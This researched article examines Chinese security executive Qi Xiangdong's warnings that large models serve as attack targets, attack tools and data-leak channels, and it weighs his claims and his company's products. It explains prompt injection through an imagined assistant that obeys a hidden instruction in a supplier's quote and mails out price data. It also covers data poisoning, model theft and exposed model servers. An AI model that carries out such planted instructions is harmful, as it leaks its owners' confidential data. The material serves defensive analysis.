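# Qi Xiangdong on large models as attack targets, attack tools and leakage channels

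## Who Qi Xiangdong is and what the three roles mean

Qi Xiangdong (齐向东) is the chairman of Qi An Xin (奇安信, or QAX), a large Chinese cybersecurity company. Since ChatGPT arrived, he has warned about the security of "large models" (大模型), the usual Chinese term for AI models trained on vast amounts of data. He warns that a model can be an attack target, when attackers go after the model itself; an attack tool, when they use it against someone else; and a leakage channel, when confidential information leaves an organisation through it, sometimes without any attacker involved.

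Qi holds two public posts besides his company one. When the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, interviewed him about ChatGPT in March 2023, it introduced him as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) and vice-chairman of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official body for private business. The CPPCC is a national advisory body whose members submit policy proposals each March. Qi's proposals usually concern his own industry. In 2025 they dealt with AI security and the software industry, as Du reported in *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025). In March 2024 he proposed "AI + security", and according to 奇安信 (2024), the company put its own security model, QAX-GPT, on general sale that month.

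Qi An Xin sells security software for computers, cloud systems and data, platforms that collect the resulting alerts, and the services of staff who respond to break-ins. Qi said in his June 2024 keynote that the company had more than 3,000 service staff. The speech was printed in 奇安信's *2024 北京网络安全大会专刊* (2024), a conference issue of the company magazine. The buyers are mostly large institutions. Of 30 mock attacks on clients' networks in June 2023, 43% were for government departments and 20% for finance, according to 奇安信's *网安 26 号院* (2023), an earlier issue of the magazine. In May 2024 finance led with 32% of 31 exercises, ahead of government departments at 13% and centrally owned state enterprises at 10%. These figures cover only two months of one service, but the big state banks and energy groups also send speakers to the company's annual Beijing Cyber Security Conference (BCS).

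Qi An Xin has a state-owned ally in China Electronics Corporation (中国电子), which co-sponsored the 2023 Beijing Cyber Security Conference. There the group's chairman, Zeng Yi, promised full support for Qi An Xin's core technology. A year later its general manager, Li Ligong, described Qi An Xin as the group's cybersecurity platform (以奇安信为网络安全平台) in its work as part of the "national team". The speeches, as the magazine printed them, show a close tie, but neither includes a figure for the group's shareholding in the company.

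### Where the threefold account comes from

Qi is not known to have named all three roles together in any dated speech, proposal or interview, so there is no original Chinese phrase to quote. The three-part summary combines statements he made on different occasions.

Du's article, which *China Daily* ran on 10 March 2025 during the annual CPPCC session, comes closest to describing all three roles together. In it, Qi spoke of "security risks like data breaches and fraud", and the next paragraph adds that Qi An Xin had detected many attacks on DeepSeek, the Chinese model that had become famous that winter. Breaches, fraud and attacks on a model correspond to leakage channel, attack tool and attack target. But Qi doesn't classify them that way in the article, and a data breach need not happen through a model.

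In a Chinese editorial from the same month, 奇安信 (2025) attributed to Qi a warning about 数据泄露、漏洞利用、"深度伪造" ("data leaks, exploitation of vulnerabilities, 'deepfakes'"). The sentence ties these risks to new uses of AI such as smart finance and smart transport, and does not specify whether the vulnerabilities are in models or in the systems around them, so the list matches the three roles less well than it first appears to. Four days after Du's article, Ouyang (2025), in *AI advance prompting security safeguards*, reported Qi's view that AI makes cyberattacks more sophisticated and harder to detect, which covers only the attack-tool role.

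In his earlier keynote at BCS on 6 July 2023, Qi explicitly described the tool role, saying that ordinary people who do not understand code can now write phishing e-mails and trojans (不懂代码的普通人也可以编写钓鱼邮件和木马). He perhaps hinted at the target role when he said that AI draws its intelligence from data, so a data security accident could leave it with none. He also spent much of the speech on leaks, but he traced them to cloud storage, dishonest insiders and stolen accounts, never to a model. The word "channel" came from a colleague, Liu Qianwei, a vice-president of the company, who said at BCS in June 2024 that AI lowers the threshold for attackers and "adds channels for data leakage" (增加了数据泄露的通道), as 奇安信 recorded.

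Others were making the same points by then. 刘 and 李 (2023), in *数据投喂泄露隐私,算法生成虚假信息,大模型时代怎么防范安全风险?*, described an expert report on privacy leaks, polluted data and attacks on models that was released at a conference in Wuzhen that November. The foreword to 阿里云's *大模型安全研究报告* (2024), a study by Alibaba Cloud and more than thirty other organisations, lists injected instructions and cyberattacks becoming possible for ordinary people (网络攻击平民化) among the new risks. Qi did not discover these dangers, but his claims about how large they are and whether his remedy fits them deserve checking.

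### Target, tool and channel

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and any document under discussion as a single stream of text, and nothing in the model reliably separates instructions to follow from material to read. Prompt injection exploits this: an attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model then acts for the attacker. The attacker may type the instructions into the chat window or plant them in a web page or document that someone else's assistant will read. Planted instructions are worse for a company because the victim does nothing unusual.

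Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker slips doctored examples into the data from which a model learns. The finished model then has a fault, which may show only when a particular phrase appears. In an interview about robots with 中国电子报 (2026), a Chinese electronics newspaper, Qi mentioned data poisoning (数据投毒) and polluted databases together, but they need different repairs. A poisoned model has the fault in its parameters and may need retraining. A polluted database supplies bad information to a sound model that looks things up in it, so cleaning the database should be enough.

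Attackers can also steal a model. *人工智能安全*, a lecture by 冀 at Zhejiang University, treats theft as a main class of attack alongside poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model, such as a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car takes for a green light). A thief can copy the file that holds the model's parameters, or send the model many questions and train an imitation on the answers. The second method requires no break-in and can look like heavy ordinary use.

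The most obvious way to attack a model is through the server it runs on. Anyone who gets into that server can read what users typed, interrupt the service or delete the model. In February 2025, 奇安信 (2025) warned of such damage at installations that anyone could reach without a login. Security companies are used to protecting servers, and passwords and firewalls help a good deal, but these defenses do very little against an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF.

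When attackers use a model as a tool, it mostly saves them labour. A model that can write and explain programs can also search them for flaws, such as a place where a program accepts input without checking it. This helps maintainers repair the flaws, but it also helps intruders exploit them, and the model can write code for either group. Qi told the World Internet Conference that ChatGPT can "increase hackers' productivity". This covers both experts working faster and beginners doing things they could not do before. The beginners would make more difference because there are so many of them. Scientists with no security products to sell have raised a similar concern. After a meeting in London in April 2026, a group including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell warned that, on present trends, non-state actors with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack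 within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

Attackers can use models to deceive people without any code. A model can write fluent phishing messages, suited to the recipient, that are meant to get the reader to hand over a password or open a harmful file. Deepfakes deceive people by imitating faces and voices. Qi said in his 2023 keynote that imitating a voice takes 30 seconds of audio. At BCS in 2024, visitors could scan their faces and watch a convincing fake video of a film star appear in real time. Staff at the stand then explained that Qi An Xin's research institute could detect such fakes.

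The simplest leak happens without an attack, when an employee pastes a draft contract into an outside chatbot. The text is then on another company's computers, under terms that set how long it stays there and whether the company may use it for training.

A model also memorises some passages from its training data more or less word for word, and the right question can make it repeat them, including a private telephone number. *大模型也不安全* (皮, 2025), a set of student seminar slides from the Beijing Institute of Technology, presents two methods for extracting such passages. One is Zlib, which shares its name with a common compression program. The usual idea is to compare how predictable a passage is to the model with how far the program can compress it. If the passage is highly predictable but compresses poorly, the model has probably memorised it.

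The remaining way data can leak is through assistants used inside an organisation. Such an assistant can usually open more files than any one employee is allowed to see. Unless the software checks who is asking, the assistant will include the contents of restricted files in its answers to anybody.

### One assistant in all three roles

An imaginary manufacturer connects an assistant to its internal documents. When an employee asks a question, a search program picks a few relevant passages from those documents, the software passes them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer. The firm also lets the assistant send e-mail, which makes it an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools and accounts as well as answering questions.

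The first problem involves no attacker. The IT department built the search index from an account that can open every file, and nobody added a check on what the person asking is allowed to see. When a trainee asks how bonuses work, the answer quotes the directors' salary file. If an outside provider runs the model, the salary figures have also left the firm.

Next, a supplier sends a quotation that contains a hidden instruction to look up the firm's other price agreements and mail them out. Some weeks later, a buyer asks the assistant to compare quotations. The search program fetches the supplier's document from the archive, and the assistant carries out the hidden instruction along with the comparison. The attacker targeted the assistant, and the result for the firm is a leak. A 2026 list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, includes instructions in documents or search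 results that alter an agent's task, and tools that send data out. 紫牛新闻's *奇安信联合华为昇腾发布智能体安全联合解决方案* (2026) cites the list in announcing a product from Qi An Xin and Ascend, Huawei's AI chip line, that is meant to counter these risks.

Finally, suppose an intruder has stolen an employee's password. Without an assistant, the intruder has to search the firm's systems by hand, as Qi An Xin's own testers did in a mock attack that the company described in July 2023. The testers, who used no AI, found a spreadsheet of accounts and passwords in plain text on servers they had already taken over. One password opened a monitoring platform that controlled 137 other servers, and a flaw in an administrators' gateway gave them a further 211 systems. If an assistant had that spreadsheet in its index, an intruder would only have to ask for the passwords, and could then have the assistant draft a payment request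 in the finance director's style. The firm's assistant would then be both an attack tool and a leakage channel.

So the roles overlap, and a tally of incidents by role would count some twice. The roles are still useful for choosing defences. A permission check in the search program would have stopped the trainee. It might well have failed against the supplier, because the assistant was working on behalf of the buyer, who is probably entitled to see price agreements. Requiring a person to approve outgoing mail would have helped in that case. Private deployment, which means running the model on the firm's own servers, keeps the passages away from an outside provider but doesn't prevent the other failures.

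### Endogenous security

Qi's remedy throughout is endogenous security (内生安全), which the Beijing Cyber Security Conference renders in English as "built-in security". It means building protection into an information system from the planning stage instead of adding separate devices afterwards. Qi An Xin proposed it in 2019, before ChatGPT, so it was not a response to large models. In the 2023 keynote, Qi described its core as unifying business security and network security. He compared it to an immune system that gains antibodies from each virus it defeats, because the results of real attacks feed into the next round of planning. By 2025 he was complaining that customers still bought whatever was missing from the lowest bidder, according to *专家热议AI时代网络安全* (林, 2025). In June 2026 he wanted institutions to stop chasing flaws and defend themselves on the assumption that flaws exist, according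 to *告别“哪里漏补哪* (王 and 晓风, 2026).

Qi An Xin also stands to gain business from this advice. Chen Huaping, a vice-president, told a forum in 2023 that security suppliers had mostly helped build systems but had been absent from planning and running them. He said the company's strategy was to enter both stages and so enlarge the industry. A customer who accepts endogenous security brings in the supplier earlier and keeps it longer. The advice may still be right, because in the imaginary firm a permission check would have been easiest to add before the IT department built the index.

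## 2023 and 2024: chatbots, hackers' productivity and AI as a defence

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Qi saw it as a tool that helps people work faster, including hackers. He told the World Internet Conference in an interview that it might replace some junior programmers and copywriters, but not people in general. He said people should play the key role in defence, and rejected the idea that AI can defeat AI. The conference published only an English summary of his remarks, so it is unclear exactly what he was rejecting. He may have meant that software can't defend systems alone, or that AI gives defenders no special answer to attackers who use it. In the same interview, he said his team was already training a ChatGPT-like model to find threats and bugs. By June 2024, he was telling his own conference that whoever has AI will win.

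### July 2023: a speech about data

Qi's BCS keynote of 6 July 2023 fills seven pages of the company magazine, and less than a tenth of the text concerns AI. He opened by comparing generative AI to a volcano that erupts after years of quiet. Later he discussed forged voices, citing a Canadian couple who lost more than 20,000 dollars, and claimed that people who can't code can now write trojans. He said the number of hackers was therefore jumping and the balance between attack and defence had broken. His example was a resident of Fujian who lost 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes to a face-swap fraud. That case shows AI helping a swindler, but it doesn't show that beginners were becoming hackers, because a face-swap fraud needs no trojan.

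Most of the speech was about data, which Qi said now moves constantly between systems, controls physical machines and is worth stealing. He worried about thieves who copy data slowly enough to look like ordinary users, and about flaws in open-source software. 奇安信 said it had checked 160 million lines of code in 1,780 open-source components and found 2.65 million defects, or about 16 in every thousand lines.

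Qi set a goal of "zero incidents" (零事故), meaning no business interruptions, data accidents or regulatory breaches. He argued that the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing had proved this possible, because Qi An Xin protected the Games and recorded no incident. But the company was reporting on its own work, and a few weeks of exceptional security are weak evidence that an ordinary manufacturer could do the same for years.

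His remedies did not include AI. He wanted organisations to monitor their business processes as well as their devices, check what staff do with their access, and put more effort into daily operations, where defenders adapt as attackers change methods. This matched what he had said in March. The company was paying attention to large models, since the Beijing Cyber Security Conference gave their security its own forum that year. Data was also a main topic at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which opened in Shanghai on the day of his keynote (李, *WAIC聚焦产业数据价值化 区块链和隐私计算将构筑可信基础设施*, 2023).

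### From rejected idea to sales slogan

A month after the keynote, Qi An Xin released a "security robot" called Q-GPT, later QAX-GPT, according to Gelonghui's *Qianxin (688561.SH)*, a financial news item on what the company told investors. The robot is a language model that reads the alerts from a client's security equipment and judges which matter. Global Times called it China's first industrial-grade product of the kind. By early September a Beijing rival, NSFocus, had also launched a security model, according to China Daily's *NSFocus harnesses AI to bolster network security* (2023). In November, 刘 and 李 found exhibitors in Wuzhen offering protection for large models on the principle of "beating magic with magic". An IT manager from the state oil company Sinopec used the same phrase at BCS the next June to argue that AI should solve the security problems it creates.

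Qi took up a version of this idea in March 2024, when he presented his "AI + security" proposal to the CPPCC. He called for "intelligence against intelligence" (智能对抗智能), but also wanted people and machines to develop together. He gave three reasons for concern: AI aggravates threats such as data leaks and fraud, increases attackers' advantage over defenders, and makes weapons more autonomous. Unlike the description of large models as attack targets, attack tools and leakage channels, this list is almost entirely about misuse and hardly covers attacks on the models themselves.

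Qi proposed that the government support "AI + security" as it had supported electric cars, with a special fund, subsidised loans and research grants for developers, prizes for breakthroughs, and subsidies for customers who use the products. He also wanted leading firms in each industry to form alliances with security companies and try out the technology in real settings.

### Twelve threats, imagined and real

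Around the time of the CPPCC session, Qi An Xin published a report on 12 threats from the malicious use of AI. Ten are ways of using AI against somebody, from deepfakes and phishing to autonomous weapons. The other two are attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars and the weaknesses of language models. The report lists the best-known leak of the period under language model weaknesses. In spring 2023, Samsung let its chip engineers use ChatGPT to fix source code, and in less than a month employees had leaked confidential material through it three times, including the code and notes from internal meetings.

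The report is useful as history because, for ten of the threats, its analysts wrote one paragraph on what people imagined and another on what was really happening. The second often described a smaller threat than the first. They judged that AI password-guessing was hardly better than the older tools. WormGPT and FraudGPT, chatbots that criminals could rent by the month, used dated models and might be scams aimed at other criminals. The analysts were sure that ChatGPT had written parts of some malicious programs, but they had not seen any malware that AI controlled. The exception was deepfakes, where they saw real and growing harm.

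The best evidence at the time for Qi's claim about hackers' productivity came from Microsoft and OpenAI. In February 2024, according to 奇安信's summary of their notice, they described several state-backed groups using language models to write simple scripts, fix errors and understand web technology. This was a productivity gain for people who were already hackers. In January 2023 the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future had counted more than 1,500 references, on the dark web and in closed forums, to using ChatGPT for malicious code. That is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many of these references led to an attack.

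Researchers at the University of Illinois gave language models a browser and other tools, and in laboratory tests the resulting agents broke into vulnerable websites without human guidance. Their successful attacks included SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a site's database through an input field. In March 2024, Qi An Xin's analysts still considered fully automated attacks to be at the proof-of-concept stage, but expected usable systems within one or two years.

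For phishing, they cited an experiment by the company Cyxtera in which AI raised the success rate of fraudulent e-mails from 0.69% to 20.9%. They added that researchers may not work the way attackers do. The same report opens with a 3,000% rise in deepfake fraud and a 1,000% rise in AI-written phishing during 2023. The deepfake figure came from Onfido, which sells identity checks, and the report's summary gives no source for the phishing figure. Without the number of cases at the start, readers can't tell from either figure how common the crime had become.

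The March 2023 claim that ChatGPT would save hackers labour held up well, but there was much less evidence for the stronger claim, made that July, of a surge of new hackers who can't code. Many large thefts of the time required no new techniques. In 2024, intruders took data from about 165 corporate customers of the cloud company Snowflake by using stolen passwords, some of them years old, on accounts without a second login check.

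### June 2024: too many alerts, too few people

Qi devoted his next BCS keynote, "AI-driven security" (AI驱动安全), in June 2024, entirely to AI. He began with a staffing problem. Security equipment raises an alert whenever it detects something odd, and most alerts are harmless. A company that automatically blocks everything suspicious will interrupt its own business, so it needs enough people to check the alerts first.

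Qi cited a survey of companies with more than 10,000 employees, but did not say how many companies it covered. Of these, 86% had fewer than ten people on security operations and assessed under 5% of their alerts. Another 13% had ten to thirty people and assessed between 5% and 10%. The remaining 1% had larger teams but assessed only about 10%. Qi also said that Qi An Xin had handled 2,959 emergencies, and that in every case the victim's equipment had raised an alert that nobody followed up.

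The second finding is less striking than it first appears. A large company can receive 100,000 alerts a day, so some will probably precede any break-in, but they will also precede days without one. To show that reading the alerts would have prevented the damage, we would need to know how clearly they stood out from the rest. Still, the backlog is a plausible problem, and a language model seems well suited to it.

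Qi then promised gains at three stages. AI that reads every alert would cut missed threats by 90%, a tenfold improvement. Linking the different devices would cut the remaining 10% to 0.1%, a further hundredfold improvement. Tracing and responding to an attack would take minutes or seconds instead of a day, and he counted this as a thousandfold improvement. These figures are rough estimates of what might happen if each stage worked as hoped, and he offered no trial of all three stages together.

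He also set three conditions. The AI needs good data, both broad and recent. It needs an orderly security system to act through, for which he recommended endogenous security. And the industry needs common standards, because equipment from different makers can't read each other's data or accept the same commands. Common standards would help customers of any supplier, but the data condition mostly helps Qi An Xin. Qi said that only the company with the most experts, the most critical facilities to protect and the most emergencies to handle could collect such data, then listed his company's market positions and its 38 billion samples. To show the difference that data makes, he compared his own model with ChatGPT on one malicious web address, which is weak evidence because he was selling the model and chose the example. ChatGPT gave general advice, while his model identified the address as malicious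 and explained why.

He said in this speech that whoever has AI would win future contests between attackers and defenders (得AI者得天下, literally "who gets AI gets the world").

### Sixty times faster than whom?

QAX-GPT went on general sale on 20 March 2024. At the launch, Zhang Zhuo, the vice-president in charge of the robot, said it assesses alerts more than 60 times as efficiently as a person. The company produced this figure itself, and its account of the launch describes no test method.

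The 60-to-one ratio probably compares a machine's day with a person's day. The company put the robot's capacity at more than 30,000 alerts, which at that ratio leaves about 500 for the human. Qi told Global Times that an expert handles 120,000 alerts a year, or 500 on each of 240 working days. In his June keynote he described a client whose 12 staff got through 6,000 alerts a day, again 500 each. If the machine runs for 24 hours and the person works for eight, the longer hours alone account for a factor of three. The multiple also varied. Qi told Global Times it was 70, and the company's president, Wu Yunkun, said in June that one model does the work of 50 to 60 engineers.

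Accuracy matters more than speed, and the company claimed that the robot raised about half as many false alarms as people and missed only 5% as many threats. Qi said that at the client with 12 staff, the robot assessed all 100,000 daily alerts, missed 0.05%, and found more than 700 real ones that people had overlooked. But measuring the miss rate requires knowing the correct answers for alerts that nobody had time to read. The company did not explain its method, which might have been to use a smaller set of alerts that experts had already labelled or to plant its own attacks.

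Qi also reported 100% accuracy on real incidents, from a defence exercise at a large nuclear power company. The client found 15 incidents with the robot's help, and the robot caught two serious ones that experts had missed. If the 100% refers to those 15, it is weak evidence, since a system that is right only 82% of the time would get 15 out of 15 about once in twenty tries. Wu gave more detail about the AI virus scanner made by Qi's company, reporting a detection rate of 97.9% and a false-alarm rate of 0.009% on a sample of more than 1.32 million files. The older scanner's false-alarm rate was 0.04%.

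There was little outside evidence of how well QAX-GPT worked. An IT planner at the Bank of Beijing, which had worked on it with the company for months, said at the launch that its accuracy and speed had reached the level the bank hoped for, but he gave no numbers. Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises fight AI hackers with robotic guardians* (2024) repeated the company's own rating from March, which put the robot close to an intermediate-level expert.

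### Did Qi change his mind?

There are good reasons to doubt that Qi simply reversed himself between March 2023, when he gave people the key role, and June 2024, when he said that AI decided the contest. He was already building a defensive model when he gave the 2023 interview, and in the 2024 speech he warned that installing a large model would not be enough. His colleagues were more cautious still. At the same conference, Wu said that AI was no silver bullet, and another vice-president, Han Yonggang, said that it could assist a security team but not yet replace one.

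The two statements also address different questions. The 2023 one was about whether AI can defeat AI, while the robot of 2024 mostly reads a backlog of alerts, whoever or whatever caused them. In the June keynote, Qi listed costly attacks, such as the one on the American health insurer UnitedHealth, but didn't attribute any of them to AI. His case for the robot would be just as strong if hackers didn't use AI. He discussed attackers who do use it only at the end, where he relied on a comparison with nuclear weapons.

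Qi's view of who should make the decisions still changed, even though he never held that defenders should do without AI. In July 2023 he proposed countering clever attackers with people who could adapt. A year later he described people mainly as the bottleneck, and the company was aiming for 95% automated operations. The change could well have been sincere, because models improved quickly and his engineers had spent a year working with them. It also coincided with the product's launch, since he left AI out of his remedies a month before the robot's first release and presented it as indispensable three months after it went on general sale.

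### The seller's interest

The timing of the company's actions in March 2024 makes the commercial objection hard to dismiss. In the threat report, the company advised institutions to deploy detection tools and assessment services promptly. On 1 March, just after the report came out, it launched a package that included both and told investors that QAX-GPT would soon be on sale. The proposal, which included subsidies for customers, came next. The robot went on sale on 20 March. At the launch, the company also promised that a single device, priced from 20,000 yuan, would stop 99.99% of ransomware attacks on small firms, as Chen reported in *QAX-GPT Security Robot goes on sale for the whole industry* (2024). The editor of the company magazine concluded that it was time to plan "AI + security" investment.

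Qi An Xin was not unusual. A month earlier, the research firm Gartner had warned in *预测2024* (2024) that expectations of generative AI in security were inflated and some of the claims unrealistic. Most of the new functions only let staff query existing products in ordinary language, and past attempts to automate complex security work had seldom fully succeeded. Gartner still expected AI to bring lasting benefits, and advised buyers to prioritise tools that make their staff more capable over those that only automate tasks.

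The usual reply, that a security company sees attacks nobody else sees, has considerable force. Qi An Xin had thousands of service staff, an emergency hotline and experience of nearly 900 attack exercises, and a university researcher can't easily obtain a state bank's alert logs. The company's analysts also published conclusions that didn't help sales, such as the one on password-guessing. But the reply supports the company's claims about attacks much more than its claims about its robot, which any client could test against its own staff on the same alerts. Outsiders also need details to check the claims about attacks. The threat report's summary states that several state-backed groups had used AI in more than ten attacks, but it doesn't name the groups or give dates.

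## 2025: DeepSeek and the risks of running models in-house

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones and was free to download. Within about a month, local governments, banks, hospitals and more than 20 centrally owned state firms had adopted DeepSeek's models, according to the February issue of QiAnXin's magazine (QiAnXin, 2025). Low cost was one attraction. The magazine's editor, Li Jianping, complained that adopting a large model had also become a way to show progress on the government's "AI+" campaign.

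Some of these organisations connected their systems to a model on someone else's computers (接入), while others installed one on their own servers (部署). Only the second is private deployment. Its appeal is clear after the Samsung leaks, because the text that employees type into a model on the firm's own machines never reaches an outside company. DeepSeek's own service gave customers further reasons to prefer private deployment. On 28 January, during a flood of hostile traffic, the service stopped accepting new users without a Chinese phone number. Two days later, the security company Wiz found that one of DeepSeek's databases was exposed, with more than a million records, including users' prompts and access keys. DeepSeek took the database offline after Wiz alerted it.

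An organisation that runs its own model also has to secure the server, and Qi An Xin argued that most were doing this badly.

### 88.9% of what?

Qi An Xin runs a mapping platform called Hunter (鹰图), which searches the internet for connected devices and identifies the software on them. It had found 8,971 servers with Ollama, a free program for running language models on your own computer. Of these, 6,449 were active, and 88.9% of those, or about 5,700, were open to anyone without a login. The magazine doesn't explain how Hunter tested them. The usual method is to send a harmless request without a password and see whether the server responds.

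In his editorial, Li Jianping turned this into a claim that 88.9% of privately deployed large models were "running naked" (裸奔) on the internet. That claim is much broader than the scan supports.

A scan from the internet finds only servers that can be reached from the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so the scan misses an ordinary installation. To let colleagues use the model from their own computers, an administrator can change one setting so that Ollama accepts requests from every network the machine is connected to, without requiring a password. Hunter will still miss the server if a firewall blocks outside traffic, and it may not identify Ollama behind a login page. The sample therefore leaves out most servers run by careful administrators, which makes a high percentage of unsecured servers almost inevitable.

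So about nine in ten of the active Ollama servers visible from the internet were open. The share of all private deployments that were open could be far lower, but calculating it would require a count of those not visible from the internet. If there were 50,000 private deployments, for example, 5,700 open servers would be about 11%.

The scan also covered only one program, and the magazine doesn't give the servers' countries or owners, or how many ran DeepSeek. Some may have belonged to students or hobbyists. The article uses the figure to illustrate the haste of ministries and state firms, but it is unknown how many of the servers were theirs.

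Still, 5,700 open servers are a real problem. By March, three national vulnerability databases and the national cybersecurity notification centre had issued warnings about unauthorised access to Ollama, according to 奇安信.

### What other scans found

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a later joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found many more exposed servers, counting 175,000 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, nearly a third were in China, which would be more than 50,000 hosts.

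This total is not directly comparable with Hunter's, because a 293-day scan also picks up machines that are online only briefly. SentinelOne found that a persistent core of 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity, and this figure is a better comparison for Hunter's 6,449 active servers. It is still more than three times as high, though Hunter's count may not have been worldwide. Like Qi An Xin, SentinelOne could count only what was visible, so its scan confirms widespread exposure but does not show what share of private deployments was open.

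*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, an empirical study of publicly accessible models, attributes their exposure to insecure default settings and configuration mistakes. With Ollama, the cause is usually an administrator's mistake, since the default setting blocks outside access.

Attackers were searching for such servers too. The security company GreyNoise set up decoys that imitated AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Analysts thought the attackers were mainly mapping targets for later. The decoy data doesn't measure how many real servers attackers broke into, but it suggests that an open server is likely to be noticed.

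### What an intruder could do

The easiest thing to steal is computing power. Strangers can use an open Ollama server as easily as staff can, while the owner pays for the hardware and electricity. QiAnXin reported that automated scripts had found open DeepSeek servers and used them so heavily that some crashed. Criminals already had a market for stolen computing power, selling access to DeepSeek through stolen keys for 30 dollars a month.

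An intruder can also delete the model, because Ollama accepts that command through the same interface it uses for questions. A firm running a standard DeepSeek model can download it again and loses only some time, but a firm that has trained the model further on its own material and kept no copy loses much more.

Reading confidential data is probably harder than the company's warning suggests. Ollama passes text to the model and returns the answer, while other programs usually hold the firm's documents and past conversations. An intruder can reach those records if the other programs are open too, or if a second flaw allows them to run code on the server. Qi An Xin's list of dangerous flaws for early 2025 included a code-execution flaw in Ollama.

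In February 2025, Baidu's security team caught intruders attacking Chinese servers through ComfyUI, another tool for running AI models. The intruders entered servers that required no login and made ComfyUI load a poisoned model file they had already uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Loading the file ran their code, which gave them control of the machine and a route into the internal network.

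A server that scans can't detect may still be vulnerable. In an authorised test at a large company, Qi An Xin's staff used a previously unknown flaw to take over an internet-facing machine. They used a second such flaw to take over the gateway through which administrators log in, and from there they took control of the container that ran the company's model. Real attackers could then have read the data stored in the container or altered the model's answers. The 88.9% figure makes open servers seem more typical than the scan can show, but it doesn't count this kind of break-in.

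Criminals also targeted people trying to install DeepSeek. In March, a platform of China's industry ministry warned of fake installation tools that planted remote-control software. Qi An Xin's researchers found two counterfeit DeepSeek packages for Python programmers and warned that such packages could steal access keys. The code they published collects only a user name, the machine's name and one setting, and they suspected it was a trial run.

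### DeepSeek as a target

XLab, a Qi An Xin research laboratory, tracked a month of attacks on DeepSeek's online service. On 30 January, attack commands rose to more than a hundred times their number two days earlier, as two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) joined in. Most of these attacks tried to overwhelm the service with traffic, and others tried to guess passwords. Any popular website can face both, so they are weak evidence of vulnerabilities specific to large models.

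The February magazine described a pattern of hostile foreign forces attacking successful Chinese products. But in March, XLab found that the main botnet in the DeepSeek attacks had also knocked out X, Elon Musk's American social network. XLab described the operators as professional hired hands (职业打手), so identifying the botnet doesn't show who hired them.

Tests of the model itself are better evidence. The magazine reported that Cisco's researchers had succeeded in every attempt to manipulate R1 with hostile prompts, and that in another test DeepSeek failed 86% of prompt-injection trials. Installing the model in-house doesn't remove these weaknesses.

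A public test of large models in China in 2025 suggested that the wider industry had similar problems. It found 281 vulnerabilities, of which 177, or 63%, were specific to large models. Ordinary server security would do little against most of those. The other 104 were presumably familiar software flaws, which supports Qi's view that customers must protect the surrounding system as well as the model. The total depends on how many products and testers took part, so it doesn't measure how unsafe a typical model was.

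### What Qi asked for in March 2025

Qi gave his fullest list of AI risks up to then in interviews during the March session of the CPPCC. He began with the security of the model itself: hidden flaws or backdoors in open-source models, insiders who tamper with training data, and databases left exposed by configuration mistakes or weak passwords. An intern at a large Chinese internet company had shown that the insider risk was real in October 2024 by planting malicious code in files used for training, which ruined nearly a month of one department's work.

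He also warned of "saturation" attacks (饱和式攻击), in which attackers use AI to launch so many attacks at once that existing defences collapse. Finally, he feared an "explosion" of cyberattacks once models are part of city management, factories and public services, where one successful attack on a model could stop production or expose private data.

The list has no separate heading for leaks, but it includes a new cause: a badly configured model server inside the organisation could leak data. The company's 2024 threat report had described leaks through an outside chatbot. Staff could still paste secrets into one, so an organisation that installed DeepSeek and became less careful might have both problems.

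The evidence for these warnings was uneven. Qi gave no example of a saturation attack made possible by AI, and the two botnets that XLab saw join the attack on DeepSeek on 30 January were variants of Mirai, long-established botnet software. Deepfake fraud was much better documented. In early 2024, an employee of a multinational company in Hong Kong sent criminals 200 million Hong Kong dollars in 15 payments after a video meeting in which they used AI to appear as the finance chief and other colleagues.

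Qi also argued that most institutions were "rather casual" about deploying large models and unaware of the risks, according to Global Times' *AI development calls for 'AI+ security'* (2025). His company could draw on research among several thousand clients, but the February magazine mentions that research without giving figures from it. Qi may have been right, but the Hunter scan provides no evidence about most institutions.

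Qi wanted the government to introduce mandatory security requirements for large models that would settle who is responsible and set standards for data, software development and daily operation. Ouyang reported that Qi also repeated his 2024 request for a special fund for "AI + security". Qi thought companies should build several layers of defence, monitor their models, prepare for emergencies and have regular security "health checks".

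A mandatory rule could have helped most with the open servers. To fix one, an administrator only has to change the setting back or put a login in front, and a regular check would find the servers that someone forgot. Neither step requires a subsidy or a new kind of product. In the same interview, though, Qi promoted his company's "red zone" concept (大模型安全红域), a set of protections covering devices, applications, data and models. Qi An Xin had also joined the rush to use DeepSeek, connecting its own security agent to it in February.

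A company that requires employees to log in to its model still needs to check what each of them is allowed to see. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of Qi An Xin's rival 360 and also a CPPCC member, made this point in a March 2025 interview with Ma, Fan and colleagues (2025), *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势*. He said that once a company puts important documents into a model's knowledge base, the model will reveal whatever it has access to there to anyone. He proposed using models to control models (以模制模) and wanted the government to encourage firms that could supply both security and AI, as his own company does.

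### June 2025: the patchwork problem

In his BCS keynote on 5 June, Qi said that more than 90% of large government bodies and companies bought security equipment from over ten suppliers, which left them with a disjointed "patchwork" (Li, 2025, *Exploring Pathways for Cybersecurity Industry in AI Era*). Customers who tried to build a coherent system faced siloed data, too little investment and incompatible products.

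To address the silos, he recommended collecting more data and linking it, so that staff could connect a warning from one device with events recorded by another. He also wanted security teams to feed what they learned from daily operations back into the system. To get suppliers to cooperate, he proposed a "lead security system architect". These proposals again applied endogenous security, this time to customers who already owned a lot of equipment.

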